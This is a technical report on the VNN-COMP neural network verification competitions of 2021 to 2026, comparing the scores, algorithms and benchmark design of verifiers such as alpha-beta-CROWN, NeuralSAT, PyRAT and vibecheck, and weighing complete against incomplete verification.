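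ETH's overall result nevertheless fell slightly, from 83 percent of alpha-beta-CROWN's score in 2021 to 80 percent in 2022. MN-BaB had caught up considerably on the small and medium-sized image classifiers for which ETH had developed its methods, but the result fell because the competition had added networks that were much larger or built differently. MN-BaB lost the most points on three new benchmarks, VGGNet16, Carvana UNet and CIFAR bias field, and on NN4Sys, which had new kinds of network.

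## Who has challenged alpha-beta-CROWN since 2023?

Alpha-beta-CROWN won every VNN-COMP from 2023 to 2026, with a different tool in second place each time. Marabou came second in 2023, the French verifier PyRAT in the first published ranking for 2024, George Mason University's NeuralSAT in 2025 and a newcomer called vibecheck in 2026.

### The rankings

In 2023, Marabou finished only 8.6 points ahead of third-placed PyRAT and gave unsound answers on the Vision Transformers (ViTs). The table shows the regular track from 2024 onwards. The last column gives the runner-up's score as a share of the winner's, so that years with different numbers of benchmarks can be compared.

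| Ranking | Alpha-beta-CROWN | Second | Third | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first version | 1200.0 | PyRAT, 1000.8 | Marabou, 751.0 | 83% |
| 2025, exact check | 1566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1430.2 | PyRAT, 1228.4 | 91% |
| 2025, small tolerance | 1600.0 | NeuralSAT, 1360.1 | PyRAT, 1218.5 | 85% |
| 2026 | 2344.0 | vibecheck, 2278.6 | PyRAT, 1813.6 | 97% |

The first ranking for 2024 is unreliable below first place. NeuralSAT came last with a score of 0, although the organisers had credited it with 489 proofs. Brix and colleagues explain that NeuralSAT and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, had lost points for correct results in an unexpected format, and they added updated results in an appendix. Alpha-beta-CROWN had the best result on all 12 benchmarks in the first ranking. Restoring points to its rivals could hardly increase its lead, so it probably beat the runner-up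 by at most 199 points.

The 2025 competition has two rankings because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The official ranking accepts a counterexample only if it exactly violates the property in the organisers' own run. The second ranking allows a tolerance of 0.000001. It is probably the better guide, because some tools earned points under the exact check for answers that were almost certainly wrong. SoundnessBench had only false properties that year, yet NeuralSAT earned points for 12 "holds" answers and CORA for 18. With the tolerance, all 30 counted as errors.

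NNV's result on the CIFAR-100 benchmark supports the same conclusion. Under the exact check, the organisers credited NNV with 190 "holds" answers and alpha-beta-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. The benchmark had 200 instances, so the two tools must have received points for opposite answers on at least 19 of them. With the tolerance, NNV had exactly 19 errors and its rank on the benchmark fell from first to last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the large number of "holds" answers.

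Alpha-beta-CROWN's lead over its closest rival shrank from roughly 15 percent of its own score in 2025 to 3 percent in 2026. This change is entirely due to Vibecheck. NeuralSAT fell to fourth place in 2026 with 1725.5 points, 74 percent of the winner's score.

PyRAT's score as a share of alpha-beta-CROWN's hardly changed in the regular track between 2025 and 2026. But seven benchmarks moved there from the extended track in 2026, including several on which PyRAT had been weak, so combining the tracks gives a fairer comparison. Across both tracks, PyRAT rose from about 70 percent of alpha-beta-CROWN's score in 2025 to 78 percent in 2026.

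NeuralSAT fell mostly because of penalties. It had 86 incorrect results on safeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench, which reduced both benchmark scores to 0. Without those penalties it would have had about 1,866 points and finished ahead of PyRAT. Ladner and colleagues do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples in their results. Invalid counterexamples are a plausible cause, because in 2026 the organisers stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the allowed region. NeuralSAT had no errors on safeNLP in 2025, and neither did nnenum, which had 54 there in 2026.

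### Where other tools came first

In 2025, no tool beat alpha-beta-CROWN on any regular-track benchmark when the ranking allowed a tolerance. Under the exact check, NNV won CIFAR-100, and PyRAT won MetaRoom, a benchmark on small camera movements, by one instance. In the extended track, NNV also won the YOLO object-detection benchmark with 71 "holds" answers to alpha-beta-CROWN's 61, and no tool refuted any of these answers.

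In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Vibecheck beat it by one instance on TinyImageNet and by 90 points on SoundnessBench. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled more instances on SoundnessBench, 59 to vibecheck's 53, but lost 150 points for one incorrect result.

The third exception was the ViT benchmark, where ACT, the tool from the University of New South Wales, answered "holds" on all 200 instances and received 100 points. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and scored 61.5. ACT's answers are doubtful because it proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with alpha-beta-CROWN's 127, and earned no points on TinyImageNet. Marabou also answered "holds" on every ViT instance in 2023, and those answers were unsound.

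Leaving ACT out of the ViT scores would raise alpha-beta-CROWN's total to 2382.5 and vibecheck's to 2313.3. The gap would grow only from 65 points to 69.

### ETH's absence

ETH last entered VNN-COMP in 2022, with MN-BaB. No ETH tool is listed among the participants from 2023 to 2026, though the organisers did not name an eighth team that withdrew during the 2025 evaluation. The competition reports do not explain ETH's absence.

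Other tools still draw on ETH's earlier work. In 2024, nnenum's developers added linear bounds that they compared to DeepPoly and CROWN. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, came seventh in 2026. Its developers cite DeepPoly, optimised slopes and beta-CROWN as the methods behind its bounds.

Researchers also used MN-BaB in work on certified training, which trains networks so that their robustness is easier to prove. The simplest approach computes interval bounds over the whole allowed region during training and penalises the network if those bounds permit a wrong answer. The resulting networks are easy to verify but less accurate, because interval bounds are loose. The same ETH lab developed two alternatives. SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box inside the region, placed around an input found by an attack. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network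 and an attack for the rest.

Networks trained in these ways can be more accurate, but interval bounds are often too loose to prove their robustness. The researchers therefore used MN-BaB to measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. A stronger verifier can raise this share, making the training method look better without any change to the network.

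Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used alpha-beta-CROWN for the same purpose when he prepared a benchmark for 2026. He trained six networks with a later method, MTL-IBP, and gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14 percent of the properties for one network. In the competition, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances he selected, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

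### GenBaB: splitting functions other than ReLU

Splitting a ReLU at 0 leaves two straight pieces, and neither needs a relaxation. Most other functions stay curved however often a verifier splits them. For example, when z lies between −2 and 2, the tightest parallel lines around z² give 0 ≤ z² ≤ 4, a vertical gap of 4. After a split at 0, the lines for the right half give 2z − 1 ≤ z² ≤ 2z, a gap of 1. Each halving of the range divides the gap by four, so it never reaches zero.

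GenBaB, which the alpha-beta-CROWN team added to its 2024 entry, extends branch and bound to such functions. It must choose both which neuron to split and where to split it. The midpoint of the neuron's input range can be a poor choice. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, splitting at the midpoint, 1, leaves the bend at 0 inside the left piece, while splitting at 0 makes both pieces linear. For other functions, GenBaB computes good split points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. To choose a neuron, it uses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound, which avoids a full pass through the network for each candidate.

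The method also covers operations with two inputs, such as the multiplications inside a Transformer. For a multiplication, the verifier can split the range of either factor.

The ViT benchmark is a good test of this kind of method, because its designers removed the images that plain CROWN-style bounds could easily verify. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. Another benchmark, ML4ACOPF, uses networks that predict how to run a power grid and then check the prediction with sines, cosines and squares. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 58 of its properties that year and PyRAT 36. The competition did not test GenBaB separately, so these results show the strength of the whole verifier.

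### BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify: learning from the search

BICCOS, which turns closed subproblems into cuts without the external solver that GCP-CROWN needs, was also new in 2024.

Clip-and-Verify (2025) uses linear constraints to discard parts of the input region that cannot contain a counterexample. The small network from the earlier sections illustrates this. Its inputs x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, and y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The property is y ≤ 2.5.

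1. Linear bound propagation gives y ≤ x1 + 2. Its maximum is 3, so the property remains unproved.
2. A counterexample needs y > 2.5, which is possible only if x1 > 0.5. The verifier can therefore clip the range of x1 to [0.5, 1].
3. In the smaller region, z1 and z2 both range from −0.5 to 2. Their upper lines become h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4.
4. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The property holds.

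Ordinary input splitting had to cut the x1 range twice to reach the same bound, while clipping reused information from the first bound.

Constraints from ReLU splits can help in the same way. In the case z1 ≤ 0, x2 is at most −x1. Together with x1 ≥ 0.5, this means x2 is at most −0.5, so z2 is at least 1 and the second neuron is stable. The verifier has narrowed an intermediate bound without another full round of optimisation.

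According to the team's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the method can cut problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a controlled system, and if that number always falls as the system moves, the controller is stable. The competition's benchmark for this task, LSNC-ReLU, has only six inputs but requires proofs over large regions. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 80 instances in 2025, and no other tool scored. In 2026, vibecheck also settled all 80, while PyRAT found 8 counterexamples but no proofs.

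### NeuralSAT: clauses instead of cuts

NeuralSAT also learns from failed branches, using a method from SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. It gives every ReLU a true-or-false variable for its phase and then repeats four steps.

1. It decides the phase of an undecided neuron.
2. It applies the clauses it has stored so far, which may fix the phases of other neurons.
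3. It computes bounds for the network with these phases, and checks whether a counterexample is still possible.
4. If not, it works out which decisions were responsible, stores a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks.

For example, the solver might make neurons 1, 5 and 9 active and prove that no counterexample exists in this case. If the proof depended only on neurons 1 and 9, the solver stores the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 9 is inactive". Whenever it later makes neuron 1 active, it can set neuron 9 to inactive without computing a bound.

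BICCOS would write the same fact as b1 + b9 ≤ 1, where each b is 1 if its neuron is active. The inequality can help earlier than the clause, which fixes a phase only after the solver has decided the other neuron, because it also rules out fractional values in the relaxation, such as b1 = b9 = 0.6. But the verifier must include the inequality in its bound computations, while applying a clause takes very little work.

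A learned clause helps mainly when the solver meets the same neurons again in a different order, because it has already closed the case that produced the clause. NeuralSAT's 2024 version added restarts, which abandon the current decisions but keep the clauses, and a parallel search of several branches. Its developers say it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. That makes its second place in 2025 more impressive, because most teams adjust their tools to the published instances.

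NeuralSAT's weakest results in 2025 were on large or unusual networks. It proved 120 of the 194 NN4Sys properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved all of them. On TinyImageNet, NeuralSAT proved 116 and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 137. Both tools solved every instance of ACAS Xu and of six other regular benchmarks.

### PyRAT: zonotopes

The French research institute CEA-List develops PyRAT. Like DeepPoly, it uses abstract interpretation, but it mainly represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols that each range from −1 to 1.

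In the small network, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so that z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. Each unstable ReLU adds a new symbol for its approximation error:

h1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3, h2 = 0.5·z2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4.

Adding them gives y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is the same as DeepPoly's, but the lower bound is worse than DeepPoly's 0 because the zonotope's lower line must run parallel to its upper line.

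The same zonotope calculation can also prove, in one forward pass, that h1 + h2 − x1 is never negative, the property from the section on alpha-beta-CROWN that no combination of slopes 0 and 1 could prove. The e1 terms cancel and leave 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which is at least 0. Because the approximation is fixed, PyRAT cannot adjust it to the property using gradient ascent, but it can split the inputs or the ReLUs when the first bound is too loose.

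Shared symbols are also useful for properties that compare two networks or two runs of one network. If both outputs contain the same symbol, the symbol can cancel when the verifier subtracts one output from the other. The competition introduced a file format for such properties in 2026, and PyRAT's team extended its zonotopes to handle them. On the new isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark, PyRAT proved 40 properties, ahead of vibecheck's 34 but behind alpha-beta-CROWN's 46.

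PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it switched to one with a GPU, and its proofs on NN4Sys rose from 40 to 163, though other changes to the tool may explain part of the increase. The switch may also have weakened PyRAT's guarantee of floating-point soundness. Its team now says that it maintains this "on CPU", so it is unclear whether its GPU proofs allow for rounding as ERAN's did.

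### Vibecheck: a verifier written with an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and letting an AI model write the code. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes and MILP with optimised slopes in the style of alpha-CROWN. It also uses star sets, which describe a set of values by linear constraints on shared variables. If these methods do not settle a property, a GPU branch-and-bound solver, which the developers describe as "maybe new", splits it further.

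In the regular track, vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164. The table shows every benchmark on which their scores differed. The last column is alpha-beta-CROWN's lead in benchmark points.

| Benchmark | Instances | Settled, alpha-beta-CROWN | Settled, vibecheck | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 38.9 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 13.2 |
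| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 11.1 |
| ViT | 200 | 123 | 111 | 6.0 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 184 | 5.2 |
| YOLO | 72 | 66 | 64 | 3.0 |
| ML4ACOPF | 69 | 68 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 150 | 148 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 1.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | −0.6 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 59 | 53 | −17.0 |

More than half of the 65-point gap came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where neither tool proved anything and all the points were for counterexamples. The benchmark's networks use the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere and doesn't show an ordinary gradient attack which way to search. Evidently alpha-beta-CROWN had a better search method. In proofs, alpha-beta-CROWN's advantage was small but fairly consistent on large or difficult networks.

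Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the regular track. It also got all 100 SAT ReLU instances right, which is stronger evidence of soundness because the answers there are known in advance.

Its second place suggests that people who know the field can now reproduce the winning design without great difficulty. The main algorithms are in published papers, alpha-beta-CROWN's code is public, and most of the benchmarks return each year, so a coding agent can test every change on hundreds of instances and compare the verifier's verdicts with those of earlier tools. The developers' expertise probably mattered too. Bak has helped organise the competition for years and created nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh in 2026. The result does not show how well someone without that background would have done, or how much of the design the model produced on its own.

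Other newcomers had more trouble with coverage and reliability than with the core method. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. It averaged 91 points on the 11 benchmarks it entered but earned nothing on the other 13, so its overall score was less than half of vibecheck's. Agate, written by one unaffiliated developer, scored 0 because of its invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck avoided both problems and ran on every benchmark in its first year.

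## Do the scores show that complete verification beats incomplete verification?

The scores only partly support this conclusion. The winners of VNN-COMP are complete verifiers, at least for ReLU networks, and branch and bound lets them prove many properties that a single relaxation cannot. But complete and incomplete verifiers alike earn points for settling instances before a deadline, and some benchmarks consist largely of instances on which simple incomplete methods had already failed.

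### The case for complete verification

Complete tools tend to rank higher. In their report on the 2022 competition, Müller and colleagues note that the top three tools, alpha-beta-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, all ran on GPUs and combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues describe the best tools of 2026 in almost the same words. ERAN, whose incomplete mode stopped after trying a fixed list of abstractions, finished 136 points behind alpha-beta-CROWN in 2021.

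Rankings reflect many differences between verifiers, so tests that switch off branching in a single verifier are better evidence. On the ResNet6-A network, MN-BaB verified 39 of 100 images with multi-neuron constraints alone and 55 when it could also branch. The GCP-CROWN team ran a test on 39 difficult pairs, each made up of an oval21 image and a wrong class. Cuts alone ruled out the wrong class in only 4 pairs before branching began.

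However, complete verifiers did not always score well. Two of them, OVAL and Marabou, each entered seven of the eight scored benchmarks in 2021. OVAL scored 581.8 on its seven, compared with 562.8 for ERAN. Marabou scored 339.0 on its seven, compared with 563.2 for ERAN, partly because wrong answers reduced one of Marabou's benchmark scores to 0.

Completeness by itself matters little in the scoring because a timeout and an "unknown" both earn 0 points. The scores therefore don't measure what a complete verifier could prove with unlimited time.

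### Instances chosen because simple bounds fail

The selection of instances also put incomplete methods at a disadvantage. The clearest case is oval21. According to Bak and colleagues, the OVAL team chose a separate perturbation size ε for each image and network:

1. A binary search finds the largest ε at which an attack still fails.
2. A second search finds the smallest ε at which the single-neuron relaxation, with fixed intermediate bounds, fails to prove robustness.
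3. The team uses the value two thirds of the way from the smaller result to the larger one.

For example, if the relaxation fails at 2/255 and above and the attack fails up to 5/255, the benchmark uses 4/255. The benchmark is designed so that a verifier that only computes this relaxation would fail on that instance. An incomplete verifier could still succeed with better intermediate bounds or multi-neuron constraints, and ERAN proved 6 properties in 2021.

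Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 25 of Oval21's 30 properties in 2022, so the benchmark is good evidence that stronger methods can prove properties that a basic relaxation cannot. However, the OVAL team searched for such properties, which makes the benchmark a poor guide to how often they occur.

The alpha-beta-CROWN team filtered the 2022 CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmark more directly, by removing every image that plain CROWN could verify. Müller and colleagues report how each network performed on test images before this step, which shows how much the filter removed. The last column is the share of attack-resistant images that CROWN could already verify.

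| Network | Resisted the attack | Verified by CROWN | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small | 37.92% | 20.14% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 40.42% | 29.08% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 39.31% | 29.89% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100, super | 38.83% | 27.53% | 71% |
| TinyImageNet, medium | 21.85% | 13.51% | 62% |

Without the filter, plain CROWN would have earned a benchmark score of roughly 75, assuming it finished in time. With the filter, it should earn nothing. If the team had drawn the 98 instances from all the attack-resistant images, plain CROWN should have proved about 67 of them. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 69 of the 98 filtered instances, or 70 percent. At the same rate on the 31 instances that plain CROWN couldn't prove, it would have proved about 89 in total, and plain CROWN's 67 is about 75 percent of that.

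The choice of ε matters just as much, because other choices could have made branching look almost unnecessary or almost indispensable. Bak and colleagues give results at both 1/255 and 2/255 for the two CIFAR-10 ResNets of 2021. Plain CROWN verified 92 percent of attack-resistant images at 1/255 and 49 percent at 2/255 on the smaller network, compared with 33 percent and 0.4 percent on the larger one. The alpha-beta-CROWN team used 2/255 for the smaller network and 1/255 for the larger one because it considered that level of difficulty appropriate.

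Relusplitter, a 2026 benchmark from George Mason University, makes the network itself harder to verify. It rewrites networks from older benchmarks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. As a simple example of how this can work, take a stable neuron whose input z ranges from 0 to 2. Its output is z, which can also be written as

1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z).

Both ReLUs are now unstable, so a relaxation needs two triangles instead of none. At z = 1, these triangles allow the output to be 1.5. The property still holds, but an incomplete verifier may no longer be able to prove it. A complete verifier can recover the exact answer by splitting, but this takes more time.

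Choosing difficult instances is a sensible way to rank strong verifiers, because an instance that every tool solves adds the same number of points to each and cannot affect their order. The alpha-beta-CROWN team found that networks trained only for certification were easy to verify with interval bounds, which made them "not ideal for competition purposes", while networks with only adversarial training were unverifiable. It combined the two kinds of training to get networks in between. But branching adds more to the resulting scores than it would on a typical set of properties.

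### SuperSimple: the same bounds without a search

In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen entered a tool called SuperSimple to find out how far basic methods could get. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes. If none of these proves or disproves the property, it returns "unknown". SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA, the library that computes alpha-beta-CROWN's bounds, so it resembles alpha-beta-CROWN without the search.

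SuperSimple came ninth of thirteen and settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, while alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164. SuperSimple has no results on eight of the 24 benchmarks. Its lack of branching cannot explain all eight, because one of them was Collins RUL, on which seven tools solved every instance. The table, based on results from Ladner and colleagues, covers the other 16. "SS" stands for SuperSimple and "ABC" for alpha-beta-CROWN.

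| Benchmark | Proofs, SS | Proofs, ABC | Share | Counterexamples, SS | Counterexamples, ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 | 99% | 29 | 29 |
| CORA | 21 | 25 | 84% | 126 | 127 |
| Distribution shift | 53 | 64 | 83% | 8 | 8 |
| SoundnessBench | 11 | 14 | 79% | 0 | 45 |
| SAT ReLU | 31 | 50 | 62% | 34 | 50 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 | 39% | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 | 39% | 662 | 662 |
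| Relusplitter | 28 | 96 | 29% | 24 | 24 |
| ML4ACOPF | 17 | 62 | 27% | 0 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 14 | 59 | 24% | 1 | 1 |
| NN4Sys | 26 | 194 | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| YOLO | 8 | 66 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 0% | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 | 0% | 35 | 38 |
| Challenging certified training | 0 | 27 | 0% | 11 | 11 |
| Cersyve | 0 | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 |

Finding ordinary counterexamples rarely requires a complete verifier. Across these benchmarks, SuperSimple found 93 percent as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 34 percent as many proofs. More than half of the missing counterexamples were on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid them from attacks.

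Of the 1,063 missing proofs, a quarter are on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the benchmark's designers had again removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. The other three quarters are harder to attribute to selection. On ACAS Xu, safeNLP and NN4Sys, nobody removed the properties that CROWN could prove, yet SuperSimple proved less than half as many as alpha-beta-CROWN. But on malware classification, branching added almost nothing. Kaulen suggests regarding a benchmark as largely solved if such a simple tool can settle nearly all of it.

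The two tools also ran on different hardware, SuperSimple on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and alpha-beta-CROWN on one with a GPU. This may matter on large image classifiers, but the running times on ACAS Xu suggest it mattered little there. Of SuperSimple's 54 proofs, 14 took about 6.5 seconds and the other 40 about 9.6, with none in between. Plain CROWN probably produced the first group and optimised slopes the second. The time limit was 116 seconds, so SuperSimple had apparently tried everything it could with more than 100 seconds left. A GPU would have computed the same bounds sooner, but would not have proved the other 85 properties.

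The older verifier nnenum ran on the same type of machine as SuperSimple, so the two can be compared on equal hardware. nnenum is complete for ReLU networks and proved far more properties on ACAS Xu (139 to 54) and LinearizeNN (59 to 14). But SuperSimple proved more on malware classification (120 to 79) and NN4Sys (26 to 22). So an incomplete verifier with fast bounds can beat a complete one that does not finish in time.

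### When the complete verifier runs out of time

Even the strongest complete verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties across the six networks that Kaulen trained for certification. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts took almost 35 days of computing. The table breaks down the results by network, with 10,000 test images for each.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
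|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The first two rows do not settle whether the wide network or the ordinary one is more robust, because the verifier timed out on some images. Certified accuracy is 60.28 percent for the wide network and 66.04 percent for the ordinary one, but some of the images that timed out may be robust too. The true figures could be as high as 74.61 percent for the wide network and 72.62 percent for the ordinary one. With a time limit, a complete verifier gives only a lower bound on robustness, just as an incomplete one does.

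Kaulen built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark from these runs. For each network, he drew two properties that alpha-beta-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. This selection works against alpha-beta-CROWN, since it had already timed out on 18 of the 60 instances. It still came first, but left 22 undecided. On one of those, vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds, which shows that a long search can fail on a property that a different attack quickly refutes.

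### Completeness outside ReLU networks

The usual guarantee of completeness depends on ReLUs, because splitting them all leaves a finite number of cases that a linear program can solve exactly. Sigmoids stay nonlinear however often a verifier splits them, as do the multiplications, exponentials and divisions in a Transformer.

A search can still prove many properties of such networks, because the relaxation improves as the pieces get smaller. If the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere in the region, a fine enough division should give a positive lower bound. But if the smallest margin is exactly 0 and the property only requires that it not be negative, the lower bounds may keep approaching 0 without ever reaching it.

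Curved functions can also need many more cases than ReLUs. For z² on the range −2 to 2, the example in the previous section, reducing the gap between the linear bounds from 4 to below 0.01 takes five rounds of halving, which create 32 pieces. In the worst case, ten such neurons have 32^10 combinations, or about 10^15, while ten ReLUs have 1,024. In practice, the search closes most cases early.

Developers limit their claims of completeness to certain kinds of network. The MN-BaB team called its tool complete for piecewise-linear activation functions, and PyRAT's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* states that the tool will reach a definite answer for ReLU-based networks, given enough time. On the Vision Transformers of 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties undecided. These results are evidence for combining branching with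 good relaxations, but not for completeness in the strict sense.

### What relaxations cannot express

Theory gives a stronger reason to use some kind of search. The barrier that Salman and colleagues measured appears even in the small network from the earlier sections, where no single-neuron relaxation can bring the upper bound on y below 3. Either splitting or a multi-neuron constraint gives the true maximum of 2.

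But such constraints are not always enough. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that the barrier remains even if a verifier can use the tightest convex relaxation for any fixed number of neurons and layers at a time. The paper gives two remedies. The first is to add specially designed neurons, which works for multi-neuron relaxations but not for single-neuron ones. The second is to divide the input region, which is a form of branching.

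These theorems apply to ReLU networks in general and don't show how often a particular trained network needs a search. In the PRIMA experiments, ERAN's incomplete methods verified all 248 images that had no known counterexample on a CIFAR-10 ResNet trained for certification, so branching could not have verified any more. On the normally trained 8×200 MNIST network, PRIMA left 299 images undecided. Beta-CROWN's search later verified many more, though it also used better intermediate bounds.

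### Fast bounds inside a search

The choice between complete and incomplete verification is partly a false one, because alpha-beta-CROWN's search computes incomplete bounds on smaller and smaller problems. In practice, it succeeds when those bounds prove the property on every branch long before it has split every unstable neuron.

Agate, a 2026 entry, looks for proofs by splitting the input region and applying interval arithmetic, which gives very loose bounds. Its developer describes this approach as complete verification. SuperSimple, by contrast, has good bounds but no search. The table gives the number of proofs for each, with alpha-beta-CROWN for comparison.

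| Benchmark | Agate | SuperSimple | Alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 85 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 162 | 161 | 418 |
| SAT ReLU | 1 | 31 | 50 |
| Distribution shift | 0 | 53 | 64 |
| Malware classification | 0 | 120 | 121 |

Agate was an early version, so some of its failures may be due to its code. But it did run the networks in the last two rows, since it returned counterexamples for them, which were invalid because of a bug. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, splitting made up for Agate's loose interval bounds, and it proved more properties than SuperSimple. On malware classification, whose networks have about 4,000 inputs, Agate proved nothing, while SuperSimple proved all but one of the properties that alpha-beta-CROWN did. On ACAS Xu and safeNLP, alpha-beta-CROWN proved far more than either of the other tools by combining good bounds with a search.

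## What do results across benchmark families say about verifier design?

The number of inputs greatly affected Agate's performance. Differences between stronger verifiers also depend on the number of inputs, as well as the number of unstable neurons and the types of layer. The table divides the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026 into four groups and gives each tool's average benchmark score in each group, calculated from the results in Ladner and colleagues. A benchmark without a result counts as 0.

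| Tool | Few inputs (6) | Image classifiers (5) | Unusual layers or outputs (4) | Others (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 100 | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Vibecheck | 100 | 95 | 78 | 99 |
| PyRAT | 83 | 72 | 43 | 87 |
| NeuralSAT | 80 | 79 | 50 | 72 |
| CORA | 70 | 18 | 0 | 60 |
| NNV | 61 | 44 | 7 | 59 |
| SobolBox | 56 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Bright | 49 | 51 | 0 | 50 |
| n2v | 45 | 29 | 8 | 59 |
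| nnenum | 40 | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| ACT | 35 | 6 | 25 | 35 |
| SuperSimple | 21 | 14 | 9 | 48 |

The first group contains ACAS Xu, Cersyve, cGAN, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU and the two-level lattice networks, all with at most six inputs. The second contains CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, VGGNet16, MetaRoom and Challenging Certified Training. The third contains the Vision Transformers (ViTs), YOLO, traffic signs and ML4ACOPF. Agate scored 0 in every group, and ACT's score of 25 in the third group comes entirely from its doubtful ViT answers.

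### Small control networks

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per property and never finished some. By 2021, six tools could each settle at least 183 of the 186 instances within two minutes. The table gives the results from Bak and colleagues for those six and ERAN.

| Tool | Ran on | Proofs | Counterexamples | Times fastest | Score |
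|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | CPU | 138 | 47 | 155 | 100 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 138 | 47 | 117 | 97.0 |
| Marabou | CPU | 137 | 46 | 115 | 94.7 |
| OVAL | GPU | 138 | 47 | 98 | 93.9 |
| Venus2 | CPU | 138 | 46 | 94 | 93.1 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | GPU | 138 | 47 | 67 | 90.7 |
| ERAN | CPU | 125 | 46 | 24 | 78.8 |

Speed decided the winner, because nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and alpha-beta-CROWN each earned 1,598 points for their answers. nnenum earned another 312 points in speed bonuses, and alpha-beta-CROWN earned 134. nnenum could be much faster on hard instances too. It proved one property in 6.4 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 64.8 seconds and Marabou and ERAN timed out.

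nnenum splits ReLUs and represents the values in each case as a star set. If it splits every unstable ReLU instead of relaxing it, the variables in the star set are just the network's inputs, so its linear programs for ACAS Xu have only five variables. Having few inputs also limits the number of cases. Each neuron in the first layer changes phase along a hyperplane in the input space, and N hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

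C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N. For 50 neurons and five inputs, that is about 2.4 million, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15, conceivable combinations of phases.

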